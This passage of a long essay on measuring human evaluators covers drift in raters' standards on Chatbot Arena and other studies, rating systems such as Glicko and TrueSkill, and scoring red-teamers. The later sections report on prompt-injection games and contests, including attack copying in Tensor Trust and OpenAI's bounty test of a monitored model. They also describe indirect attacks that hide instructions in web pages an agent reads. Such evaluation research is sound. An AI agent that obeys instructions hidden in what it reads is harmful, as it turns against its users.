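| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among votes for one answer | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Over the 7.4 months of 2024 that the data cover, rejections of the same pairs rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share of decisive votes (votes for one answer or the other) showed no trend, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +1.9 points. If voters had started to guess, that share would have fallen towards 50%. A fall of 1.9 points, the largest in the interval, would mean that about one decisive vote in nine had become a random guess, so a large loss of attention is unlikely.

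Preferences were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when few people voted on a small set of models, and later recovered about half of that. The share combines all the pairs, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out. The steady share in 2024 is good evidence that a pool's threshold can change a lot while its overall ranking stays the same, but individual preferences may still have drifted.

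The rejection rate rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. Most pairs had much shorter records. Weighted by votes, the typical pair spans about two months, so the long-term trend combines many short, overlapping ones. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rate rose more slowly, by 1.10 percentage points a month.

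### Prompts, hidden changes and the website

Rejections could have risen for reasons that have nothing to do with the voters' standards. People might have asked harder questions, companies might have changed the hidden instructions or length limits of a supposedly fixed model, or a redesign of the website might have made the "both are bad" button more tempting. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility:

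| Possible cause | Test | Rise in rejections per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjust for language, difficulty, length and type of task | 1.57 points |
| Harder prompts | Use only easy, single-question English prompts | 1.30 |
| Hidden changes to models | Use only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Hidden changes to models | Use only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
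| Website redesign | Look only at trends between major changes to the page | 2.61 |
| Website redesign | Look only at trends between any changes to the page | 1.03 |

The rise appeared in all 28 versions of the analysis and was statistically significant in 27. The exception used only prompts that recur often, and its estimate was similar (1.61) but based on few votes.

The evidence is still weakest on prompts, because the public log contains no prompt text, only labels that a language model assigned for qualities such as complexity and creativity. Voters may have learned to ask for things that older models do badly, in ways the labels don't capture. The researchers calculated that, if the unrecorded features of prompts changed over time as much as the recorded ones, all the features together would have to explain about 23% of the variation in votes on a given pair to account for the whole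 rise. The recorded features explain 2%. Prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though they could account for part of it. Asking people to judge the same saved answers a year apart would be a cleaner test.

### Voters or network addresses

Individual voters became harsher over time, so the rise in rejections did not come only from new people joining. Among 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When Chen and colleagues compared the same voter's votes on the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a standard error of 0.68. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote.

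However, each "voter" in this data is a network address. Everyone in an office or on a campus may share one, and a person who votes from home and from work may have two. Some of the change within a "voter" could therefore come from different people using the same connection, and some apparent newcomers could be old voters at a new address. Both errors make it harder to tell whether people changed or were replaced, but neither could produce a rise unless some voters, old or new, were harsher than before.

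Shared addresses probably don't explain all of the change within voters. If every later vote from an address had come from a new person, one might expect rejections to rise at about the rate seen among newcomers, 1.25 points a month, but they rose faster. The comparison is rough because people who return to vote differ from those who visit once.

The researchers think that people judge an answer against what they have come to expect from AI in general. Arena's models improved greatly, and one from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet across all battles, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%. A single good answer doesn't seem to raise expectations, since voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong model. But the average model improved at an almost constant rate, so the data can't separate the effect of better AI from that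 of anything else that grew over the same months.

### Correcting drift with frozen references

A frozen reference is a model, answer or other item that stays the same while raters keep judging it. Chen and colleagues tested how well such references could remove the drift, using eighteen models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how much harsher votes became from month to month on all the frozen pairs that didn't include it. They then subtracted that change from the votes on the model's own pairs.

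Before the correction, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and seventeen of the eighteen models seemed to be getting significantly worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the correction works better for the pool as a whole than for each model in it.

The same subtraction can help to assess individual raters. Suppose a rater rejected 15% of pairs in January and 25% in June, while the pool's rejection rate on frozen pairs rose by 8 percentage points. The rater's increase was then only 2 points larger than the pool's. It is best to calculate the rater's rates from frozen pairs too, because improvement in the models could change how often the rater rejects pairs from new models.

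Frozen models still answer new prompts, which may get harder, so saved answers to fixed prompts are a stricter reference, although raters may eventually recognise them. Removing all the drift may also be wrong. If users now need better answers, a developer will want to know how many answers fall short today, and should report that figure alongside the corrected one.

Answer keys also become outdated as raters' standards change. In August 2024, voters rejected both answers in the same fixed set of pairs at a rate 17.8 percentage points higher than in May 2023. However carefully they read, a typical voter in August 2024 would disagree with a key made in May 2023 on at least 18% of questions about whether any answer was acceptable.

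### Research ideas rated twice

Raters' standards can also become more lenient. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score research ideas from 0 to 10 in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. In each session, participants rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper in their field. The published idea was the same both times, which participants had not been told to expect.

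Between the two rounds, the team tuned an automatic scorer to the participants' first ratings and used it to select the second set of AI ideas. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the unchanged idea also scored 0.44 points higher in the second round. After subtracting each participant's change on the unchanged idea, the second set of AI ideas scored 0.16 points lower than the first.

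The study gives good reason not to trust the raw gain, but it doesn't establish that raters' standards drifted. The 95% interval for the change in the unchanged idea's rating runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true average change could be zero. The corrected result is just as uncertain, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the second set of AI ideas could have been 0.29 points better than the first, or worse.

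One control idea per person was too few, because the same person's ratings varied so much. Their reliability was 0.59, and the researchers calculated that an individual's score would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 for anyone to be confident that it had really changed. The study would have needed about 200 people with one control each to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.44. About three controls for each of the 63 participants might have worked as well, if the random errors in a person's ratings were independent.

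Zhang and colleagues also checked whether participants' priorities had changed by estimating how much qualities such as originality and clarity contributed to the overall score. They found no significant change in those weights. This resembles the Arena result, in which the threshold changed but the ranking didn't. However, this study is small and could easily have missed a modest change.

### Changes within a session

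A rater's attention can fail within minutes. For *CIFAR-10H*, a public dataset, 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat or truck, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each person's first 100 labels with their last 100. Eighteen people's accuracy had fallen by more than ten percentage points. Other people stayed accurate on the same images, so harder photographs did not cause the decline.

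Nine of the eighteen people had passed the dataset's attention checks, which required 75% correct on ten easy questions scattered through the session. One person's accuracy fell to about 15% between roughly the 100th and 120th images and then recovered. With ten checks among 200 images, a lapse of twenty images will include only about one check, and this person got nine of the ten right.

Only 0.7% of the crowdworkers declined this much, and some of them may have been unlucky. Someone who is always 80% accurate has about a 4% chance of doing at least ten points worse in the second half. Counting the people who improved by more than ten points would show how much of the decline is due to chance. The task was also short and easy, so the result probably understates the decline among people who compare long answers all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists,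 whose drafts generally needed more correction as the day went on, with some recovery around lunch.

The previous item can also affect a rater's judgment. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) presents a statistical model in which a rater's severity can change from one item to the next and depend on the quality of the previous one. For example, a rater might mark an average essay harshly because it follows an excellent one. Neither the Arena data nor the study of research ideas shows this effect, but an evaluator can easily guard against it by giving each rater the items in a different random order.

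### Hidden repeats

A hidden repeat is an item that a rater judges again without being told it is a repeat. Comparing the rater's two judgments can reveal drift that comparisons between raters miss.

For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. They worked in two batches, and in each one the software showed 40 early items again later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats and the other to 67.

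The direction of the changes matters more than their number. One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, which looks like ordinary inconsistency. If all seven had gone the same way, that would have suggested drift, because seven coin tosses all agree less than 2% of the time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator re-rated some images after six months. Agreement with the old scores was moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.54). The researchers also found that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people, which the agreement figure alone would not have shown.

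Repeats must also span the period in which drift might occur. The second annotator in the study of Zamaraeva and colleagues found 5.6% of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. Within each batch the rate was flat. Because every repeat stayed within its own batch, the repeats could not show whether the annotator's standard had jumped between the two. (The gap is only about two standard errors, so the second batch may simply have contained more annoying sentences.)

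To detect drift, an evaluator needs to know how often raters change their minds when drift is unlikely. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices of "slightly better" were the least stable. If a rater from this group agreed with their own year-old choices 68% of the time, that would not be evidence of drift. Evaluators can measure this baseline by repeating some comparisons after a short interval and others after a long one.

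It also helps to swap the two answers when showing a rater the same pair again, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did. A rater who always clicks left will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but reversing it will make all of their repeat choices inconsistent. The study also included pairs of identical answers, which a careful rater should score as identical.

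Repeated items are much better for detecting drift in a pool of raters than in one rater. Suppose a rater's rejection rate rises by 10 percentage points in six months, about the pace on Arena. On 40 repeated items, that might appear as six new rejections and two items no longer rejected. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. If 20 raters had the same result, the totals would be 120 and 40, a split that chance would almost never produce.

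Developers can't measure how stable people's answers are in most existing data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that the more widely used preference datasets lack the dates or repeated items needed to do so.

### Drift that everyone shares

Scores based on agreement cannot detect a change that affects all raters equally. Write a rater's score for an answer as its quality θ, plus the rater's own severity γ, plus a shift *d* that everybody shares. The difference between two raters is then

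$$(\theta + \gamma_A + d) - (\theta + \gamma_B + d) = \gamma_A - \gamma_B$$

If all the raters' standards shift by the same amount, *d*, their agreement doesn't change. Their average score moves by *d*, however, and a manager will naturally conclude that the answers have changed. The adjustment that Zhang and Esposito made for their two interview reviewers also fails to detect a shared shift.

Adding raters does not remove a bias that many of them share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider annotators who come to favour the same kind of reply because they work under the same stressful conditions. If a fraction *f* of the votes come from people in that state, and it raises their chance of choosing such a reply by δ, the average across all votes rises by *f*δ. With 20% of votes affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, the average rises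 by 3 points, however many votes are collected. They have no data from annotators, so whether stress has this effect is an open question. They suggest looking for changes over a session and for many raters shifting together, for example after a change in the rules.

When most raters' standards drift in the same direction, the drift most disadvantages raters whose standards stay the same. Suppose five raters decide whether each of 100 saved answers is acceptable. In January they all accept the same 80. By December, four have become stricter and accept only 60 of those 80. The fifth, Vera, still accepts all 80, so she now disagrees with each of the others on 20 answers.

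| Rater | Agreement with the other raters' majority, January | Agreement with the other raters' majority, December | Agreement with own January verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Each of the other four | 100% | 100% | 80% |

A company that scores raters by agreement would rank Vera last in December and perhaps dismiss her, although she is the only one whose judgments haven't changed. If she had become stricter too, everyone would have scored 100% in both months, and the company would have had no sign that a fifth of the verdicts had changed.

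In a forced choice, Vera would lose out only if the others had also changed which answers they preferred.

The saved answers show that the other four raters' standards changed, but not which standard the company should use. If the company needs verdicts comparable with January's, it should retrain those four. If it wants to apply the stricter standard, it should explain the change to Vera before counting her disagreements against her.

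## Learning, copying and effort in red-teamers' scores

Suppose a red-teamer has 5 successful attacks in January and 15 in June, and the judges have applied the same standard throughout. The red-teamer may have become more skilled, copied other people's attacks, made more attempts or faced easier targets. If they made 100 attempts in January and wrote every attack themselves, the June records might look like this:

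| Cause of the rise | Attempts in June | Success rate on a frozen target | Successes with other people's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater skill | 100 | Rises from 5% to 15% | 0 |
| Copied attacks | 100 | Rises from 5% to 15% | 10 |
| More attempts | 300 | Stays at 5% | 0 |
| Easier targets | 100 | Stays at 5% | 0 |

A leaderboard that counts successes shows 15 in every case.

### Ratings that allow skill to change

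Elo follows changes in skill only because recent results count for more. Glicko and TrueSkill, which Microsoft built for Xbox games, include change in the model itself. Both assume that skill follows a random walk, so a person's skill now is their previous skill plus a random step:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \gamma^2)$$

The steps average zero, so improvement and decline are equally likely. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) explains that γ² in Glicko is proportional to the time since the last update, while the programming contests TopCoder and Codeforces use a fixed γ each time a person competes. Scaling γ² with time suits red-teamers who study between contests, while a fixed γ suits those who learn mainly by attacking.

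Glicko gives each person a rating, *R*, and a rating deviation, *RD*, which measures how uncertain the rating is. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, sets out the formulas for the original system, which he invented in the mid-1990s. For a single contest against a target *T*, they are

$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3q^2 RD_T^2/\pi^2}}, \qquad E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-g(R - R_T)/400}}$$

$$RD'^2 = \left(\frac{1}{RD^2} + q^2 g^2 E(1-E)\right)^{-1}, \qquad R' = R + q\,RD'^2\,g\,(S - E)$$

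Here *S* is the result, *E* is the expected score and *q* is (ln 10)/400, or 0.005756. The factor *g* makes a result count for less when the target's rating is uncertain.

Suppose a newcomer rated 1500, with a deviation of 200, breaks a model rated 1600, with a deviation of 50. Then *g* is 0.988 and the newcomer's expected score is 0.362. The square of the newcomer's deviation falls from 40,000 to about 30,806, which makes the new deviation 176. The newcomer's rating rises by 0.005756 × 30,806 × 0.988 × 0.638, or 112 points.

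Between rating periods, the deviation grows to √(*RD*² + *c*²), up to a maximum of 350. If *c* is 40 points a month, someone with a deviation of 50 who takes a year off comes back with a deviation of 147. The same win then has very different effects:

| Red-teamer rated 1500 | Deviation before | Rating after the win | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 200 | 1612 | 176 |
| Back after a year | 147 | 1568 | 137 |
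| Established and active | 50 | 1509 | 50 |

Elo with a K-factor of 32 would add 20 points in all three cases.

Without the random steps, a player's rating can stop keeping up with their skill. Winn's *Allowing the skills to vary* describes an early version of TrueSkill that assumed fixed skill. Some beta testers played a lot and improved, but their ratings stayed low because the uncertainty in those ratings had become so small that new wins barely changed them. In a simulation of 100 players, one of whom improved in stages, allowing a small random step in skill before each game made that player's rating follow the improvement much more closely.

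Even so, the ratings of people who improve steadily lag behind their skill, because the model sets the expected change in skill to zero. At a deviation of about 75, a Glicko rating moves about as much per contest as an Elo rating with K = 32, which corrects about 4.6% of any error each time. Someone who improves by one point per contest would therefore stay about 22 points underrated.

Later results can help correct this. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) distinguishes filtering, which estimates current skill from the results so far, from smoothing, which also uses later results to revise estimates of past skill. If a red-teamer loses ten contests in March and wins most of April's, smoothing raises the estimate for late March. An organiser choosing a team today can only filter, but smoothing is better for checking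 whether someone improved before or after a training course.

These ratings don't show why a person improved. They depend on who faced which target, when, and with what result, so two red-teamers with identical results get identical ratings even if one copied every attack. *TrueSkill 2* (2018) makes its ratings more accurate by also using information such as players' experience and tendency to quit, but a more experienced red-teamer may have seen more attacks to copy.

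A rating system that responds quickly to sudden improvement also responds quickly to copying. *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) adjusts ratings more when results don't fit them, because the player may have suddenly improved. Glicko-Boost makes a similar adjustment. In Glickman's made-up example, a chess player rated 2075 outscores seven opponents rated 2250 or more and rises to 2330, instead of 2265 without the adjustment. A red-teamer who had just copied one very effective attack could get the same boost.

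A published score can rise when the estimate of skill does not. TrueSkill leaderboards show a player's estimated skill minus three standard deviations. A new player starts with an estimate of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.33, which gives a score of 0. If the estimate stays at 25 while more games reduce the standard deviation to 2, the score rises to 19. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel chose this rule in *TrueSkill* to keep lucky newcomers off the top of the leaderboards. They also noticed that some players chose opponents carefully, cheated or stopped playing to protect or raise their ratings.

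### Bank balances in Tensor Trust

Players of Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023, also chose their opponents carefully. Each player protects an imaginary bank account with instructions to a language model, and tries to get other players' models to grant access to their accounts. A player's score is their account balance. According to *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a successful attacker takes 5% or 10% of the target's balance, depending on the type of defence, and players earn a little whenever their own defence holds. At 10%, breaking into one account with $10,000 pays as much as breaking into twenty with $500 each. A rising balance can therefore come from better attacks, a better defence, richer targets or more time spent playing.

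In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) report that they had to change their game's rules soon after launch because players at the top of the leaderboard were reusing attacks on lower-ranked accounts with weak defences. They divided accounts by balance into Rookies (up to $1,500), Veterans (up to $5,000) and Legends. At first Legends could not attack Rookies at all, but this discouraged the best players from inventing interesting attacks. They then allowed attacks on lower-ranked accounts if the text met a restriction specific to the account, such as containing no vowels.

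The restriction makes it harder to reuse an attack unchanged. It also makes the same accounts harder to attack once a player reaches a higher rank, so the player's balance may grow more slowly even if they are still improving.

Players could also copy attacks from one another, because each player could read the full text and result of every attack on their account. Toyer and colleagues wanted players to use this history to repair their defences, and also expected them to reuse the successful attacks. Attack strategies spread through the game in waves.

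### How often players reused attacks

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published an analysis of 563,349 attack records from the game, 415,644 of them attacks on other players. To study whether people reused attacks they had received, the researchers compared different texts for the same player at the same moment. Simply counting reuse would be misleading, because active players both receive and make more attacks.

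Each time a player received a new text, the researchers picked up to five others that people had sent in the previous 24 hours to other accounts with the same language model and a similar balance. The player must not have used these matched texts before or received them within the next two weeks. The researchers then checked which texts the player used against someone else within seven days:

| Text | Used within a week |
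|---|---|
| Received, and beat the player's defence | 10.0% |
| Received, and revealed the access code | 7.4% |
| Received, and nearly succeeded | 1.0% |
| Received, and failed | 0.72% |
| Matched text, not received | 0.03% |

In a near-success, the model's reply began by granting access but then added more text, so the game counted the attack as a failure. Players rarely reused these attacks and seem to have copied successful ones instead.

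Attack quality could explain part of the gap between 10.0% and 0.03%, because an attack that has just beaten someone is probably better than most in circulation. But when Chen and colleagues compared the same text between players who had and had not received it, and adjusted for its popularity, the gap was still 8.8 percentage points. It was 8.3 points when they also allowed matched texts that the player received later.

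The comparison is observational, because attackers chose whom to attack. The records also don't show whether players opened their attack history or got the text from a friend outside the game. To test for sharing between friends, the researchers looked at other texts by the same attacker that the player had not received. Players used these no more often than the matched texts. This counts against general sharing between the two, though an attacker could still have shared one particular text. When the researchers excluded pairs of players who had each attacked the other at least five times, the gap fell to 5.4 points.

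They also worked backwards from 300,092 attacks to see how much reuse contributes to success. These included 18,817 successful hijacks, in which the model granted access without the attacker needing the access code.

| Origin of the text | Share of attacks | Share of successful hijacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player had received it before first using it | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Player had received a similar text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
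| Player was its first user in the game | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Others had used it, but the player had not received it | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The 23.2% figure reflects only the order of events, so some players may have found the same text elsewhere. It could also understate copying, because some "first users" may have brought a text from outside the game and others may have adapted one they had received.

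At these average rates, 100 attacks with received texts would produce 16 hijacks, and 100 with new texts would produce 4. A count of successes would rank a player who only copies far above one who only invents. (The difference is not all due to copying, since players choose which texts to reuse and whom to attack.)

Copying also rose with effort. Among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, the chance of reusing an attack was 0.4 percentage points higher if it had beaten them than if it had failed. Among players with at least 50 attacks that week, the difference was 17.4 points. Players' total past experience made little difference once the researchers accounted for recent activity. So extra attempts and extra copying may both have contributed if a player's score rises during a busy month.

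The targets changed as well. In 218 cases, people used closely related attacks on an account both before and after its owner changed the defence. The attacks' success rate against that account fell from 54% to 24%, while their success rate against other players' accounts fell only from 30% to 28%. An attacker who kept using the same attack would have seemed to get worse. Ratings that adjust for difficulty, such as Extended Elo, would reflect the change only gradually if they treated the account as the same target. Treating it as a new target each time its defence changes would be better.

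Organisers who want to reward invention could credit only the first person to use a text, but small edits would defeat a check for exact copies. Chen and colleagues grouped texts by how many short strings of characters they shared. An assistant who did not know the groupings judged that 98% of the pairs from the same group used the same technique, but also that all 30 sampled pairs that had narrowly missed being grouped were edited copies. This suggests that the method misses some copies, so organisers would need to check important cases by hand. Even then, the first person to use an attack in a contest may not have invented it.

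### More attempts and fewer successes at OpenAI

OpenAI designed a test of its own models to discourage copying. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini to keep following its operator's instructions when a less trusted message, such as a user's, conflicts with them. They paid 127 remote workers in the US to attack the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its replies. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task.

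Guo and colleagues added $30 to a combination's bounty for every worker assigned to it. Most combinations had 17 workers and a bounty of $510. The successful workers split the bounty, so a worwho helped someone else succeed would earn less. The researchers wanted to discourage such help partly because it makes individuals look more able than they are.

| System | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
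|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Trained model | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Trained model with monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

People made 60% more attempts per task against the trained model than against the original, but succeeded only a third as often. Guo and colleagues interpret the extra attempts as greater effort. Effort is probably part of the explanation, but if people moved on once they succeeded, they would also make more attempts against a harder model because fewer of them would succeed early.

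The bounty also gave workers more reason to persist on hard targets. At the average success rates, about six of 17 workers would succeed against the original model and get $85 each, while only two would succeed against the trained model and get $255 each. A red-teamer who makes more attempts under this scheme may be responding to the prize rather than showing unusual determination.

Effort affects the comparison between systems too. People made 18% fewer attempts against the trained model when it had the monitor. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the drop in attempts alone would have reduced success per task from 11.7% to about 9.7%. The monitor probably helped, since success per attempt also fell, but some of its apparent benefit may come from people giving up sooner.

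### Scores per task and per attempt

Effort can also change how red-teamers rank. Suppose Nadia and Karl attack the same ten tasks, and Nadia makes 30 attempts at each while Karl makes eight. A task counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. For simplicity, each person succeeds only once on any task they break.

| Red-teamer | Tasks broken | Total attempts | Success per task | Success per attempt |
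|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 6 | 300 | 60% | 2% |
| Karl | 4 | 80 | 40% | 5% |

Nadia ranks first per task and Karl ranks first per attempt. A developer who needs to find as many weaknesses as possible may prefer Nadia, while one whose system blocks users after a few suspicious messages may learn more from Karl. Neither score shows how many tasks Karl would break with 30 attempts at each, because the six he failed to break may be the hardest.

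It is fairer to compare Nadia and Karl after the same number of attempts. If Nadia had broken three tasks by her eighth attempt at each, Karl would lead four to three, which is much too close to show who is better. The evaluator could then give Karl more attempts.

Even success per attempt can mean two different things. For the original model in OpenAI's test, dividing success per task by the average number of attempts gives 1.1%, not the published 1.5%, and Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have calculated a success rate for each task and then averaged the rates, which gives more weight to quick successes. This choice can reverse the order of two people:

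| Red-teamer | Record on ten tasks | All successes divided by all attempts | Average of the ten success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yusuf | Breaks one at the first attempt and fails 50 times at each of the others | 0.2% | 10% |
| Greta | Breaks five, each at the 50th attempt, and fails 50 times at each of the others | 1% | 1% |

Greta breaks five times as many tasks as Yusuf, but Yusuf's average is ten times as high because of one quick success, which may have been lucky.

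Attempts also vary in how much effort they take. One person may think for an hour before sending a message, while another sends twenty small variations in the same time. Recording both time and attempts would help an evaluator tell these people apart.

### Whether red-teamers improve with practice

There is little direct evidence on how individual red-teamers improve with practice. Chen and colleagues measured which texts players reused, not whether they became better at writing attacks. Guo and colleagues published averages for each system, not each worker's progress. Tensor Trust's public data include player ID numbers and dates, so researchers could follow individuals over time, but they would have to separate learning from copying and from changes in the defences.

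There is far more data on video games. *Mastering the Art of War* (Huang, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2013) used seven months of TrueSkill ratings from over 3 million Halo players to study how skill changes with play intensity and breaks. This approach could be useful for red-teaming, but the results may not carry over, because a red-teamer's best attack can stop working once a developer fixes the weakness.

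The average success rate can rise because red-teamers are learning or because weaker ones leave. To check for learning, evaluators should compare each person's results with their own earlier ones.

Similarly, an annotator whose quality parameter rises over several months may be reading more carefully or may have learned what the rest of the pool likes. Having the annotator rejudge saved pairs with known answers would help distinguish the two.

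A developer could run a small experiment to test whether practice improves red-teamers' scores. All the red-teamers would attack a set of frozen targets with a fixed number of attempts. A randomly chosen half would then practise for a month on other targets without seeing anyone else's attacks. Afterwards, both halves would attack a second set of frozen targets that the developer had kept private. If the half that practised did better, practice would be the likely reason, since both halves would have had the same targets and number of attempts.

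## Whether the ratings measure quality

Even if an evaluator collects plenty of results, corrects for drift and fixes the number of attempts, the ranking can reliably measure something other than quality. Concluding that a low-rated person is worse at the job also requires several assumptions, which differ for annotators and red-teamers.

### From disagreement to low quality

For annotators whose score depends on how well their choices fit a shared ranking, the argument goes like this:

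1. The shared ranking puts the better answers first.
2. An annotator who departs from it has therefore made an error.
3. The error comes from the annotator, not from the items they happened to get.
4. So an annotator with a low rating is a worse judge of answers.

Suppose 100 annotators compare concise answers with detailed ones that are equally accurate. Seventy people always choose the concise answer, 30 always choose the detailed one, and nobody ever slips. If everyone casts 40 votes, the scoring methods give roughly these results:

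| Method | Score of the 70 | Score of the 30 | Estimated chance that a concise answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | None | None | 70% |
| Agreement with the majority | 100% | 0% | None |
| BBQ | 0.97 | 0.18 | Nearly 100% |
| Crowd-BT | 1 | 0 | Nearly 100% |

The scores separate the two groups perfectly, but the groups differ only in taste. Neither kind of answer is better, so the 30 have made no errors. Both methods also distort the ranking of answers. BBQ gives the 30 people's votes almost no weight, and Crowd-BT reverses them. A developer would see near-unanimous agreement even though three in ten people want the opposite.

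A developer who needs a single default style may be right to follow the 70 and make the answers concise. That doesn't justify paying the 30 less, because they did the job they were asked to do.

The argument can also fail when there is a right answer. Suppose most raters pick the better answer in 80 of 100 medical comparisons but prefer a confident answer that gives the wrong dose in the other 20. A pharmacist who gets all 100 right agrees with the majority 80% of the time. A layperson who sides with the majority 95% of the time in both kinds of comparison gets only 77 right but has the higher agreement score.

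Most people who disagree with a crowd are not unrecognised experts, so low agreement is some evidence of poor work if an evaluator knows nothing else about an annotator. But agreement scores mislead most on the questions that need an expert, which are presumably why the developer hired one. *Whose Gold?* found that crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about individual items, so the pharmacist's problem is probably common.

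Treating every disagreement with the ranking as the annotator's error is also unfair if some annotators get harder items. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a perfect rater agrees with the ranking on 90% of pairs with a 90% favourite, but on only 60% of pairs with a 60% favourite. Unlike a plain agreement score, BBQ largely accounts for this difference. But neither method can detect when the instructions for one type of task were unclear. Random assignment spreads such problems evenly across annotators, but it is impossible when, for example, only one of them reads Finnish.

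### When ignoring low-rated annotators helps

The obvious argument for these ratings is that they work. In the study by Aczel and colleagues, modelling rater quality raised the chance of finding the best image-compression method from 24% to 61% when the raters were unscreened.

This defence works when most disagreement comes from carelessness. The raters in that study compared images with an original, which leaves less room for taste than choosing between writing styles. The defence also requires careless raters' mistakes to be fairly independent and careful raters to be right more often than not. Under those conditions, giving careless raters less weight removes more noise than information.

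However, a better ranking of answers does not show that each person's score is right. Suppose 30 annotators have low ratings, of whom 25 guess and five judge well but have unusual tastes. Ignoring all 30 could easily improve the ranking of answers, but dismissing all 30 would be a mistake in five cases. (The correlations between estimated quality and agreement in the BBQ study do not help here, because both measures count the five as bad raters.)

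On subjective tasks, bad raters do not always look erratic. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three kinds of methods for detecting spammers, people who answer without doing the task. Many of the methods were about equally accurate at finding spammers, but some were far more likely to remove honest annotators who disagreed with other annotators. Most spammers' answers had much the same distribution as good annotators' answers, and the few spammers the methods reliably caught tended to follow a fixed pattern. Spammers were often less random than honest annotators, so a filter that removes the most erratic annotators may remove honest ones instead of spammers.

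A better approach is to let different groups have different right answers. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that uses annotators' backgrounds to estimate a separate answer for each group and a competence score for each person. In simulations, estimated and true competence had an average correlation of 0.81, with no significant difference between the majority and the minority, although the minority supplied only a quarter as much data. The model did worse at telling spam from real disagreement on items that few minority annotators had judged.

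This would help the 30 people who like detailed answers if the evaluator knew what set them apart. If preferences don't correlate with any recorded characteristic, the evaluator has to identify the groups from the votes, which takes more data. It would not help a lone pharmacist, who has no group.

### From successful attacks to skill

The argument for ranking red-teamers by their successes needs different assumptions:

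1. The scoring rule captures the harm that matters.
2. Everyone faces comparable opponents.
3. Each person's attacks are their own.
4. Everyone makes the same effort.
5. So a person with a higher score is a better red-teamer.

Comparable opponents are hard to arrange because two people can attack the same model in very different ways. In a direct attack, the red-teamer writes to the AI agent as its user. In an indirect attack, they hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that 5.7% of direct attacks in Gray Swan's month-long contest succeeded, compared with 27.1% of indirect ones. For behaviours that involved a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%.

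Suppose two equally skilled people both succeed at the overall rates for direct and indirect attacks. One who makes 80% of their attacks indirectly would succeed 23% of the time, while one who makes 80% directly would succeed 10% of the time. Choosing the easier route can fairly count as part of the skill if both people were free to choose, since a real attacker would choose it too, but not if the organiser assigned the behaviours.

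The same objection applies to copying, since a criminal can copy an attack as easily as a contestant can. Copied attacks are therefore a fair test of whether a system resists attacks already in circulation, but they give little evidence of who will find the next weakness. The organiser has to decide what the ranking is for before deciding whether the score is valid, both for copying and for unequal effort such as Nadia's extra attempts.

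### Success, severity, novelty and coverage

The same is true of the scoring rule, because "finds harm" can mean at least four things. Success rate is the share of attempts that work. Severity is how bad the resulting behaviour is. Novelty is how many of the attacks are new to the developer, and coverage is how many different kinds of harm the person finds. Imagine four red-teamers who each make 100 attempts at the same system:

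| Red-teamer | Successes | Severe successes | New techniques | Kinds of harm, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | **40** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Wanda | 12 | **9** | 2 | 3 |
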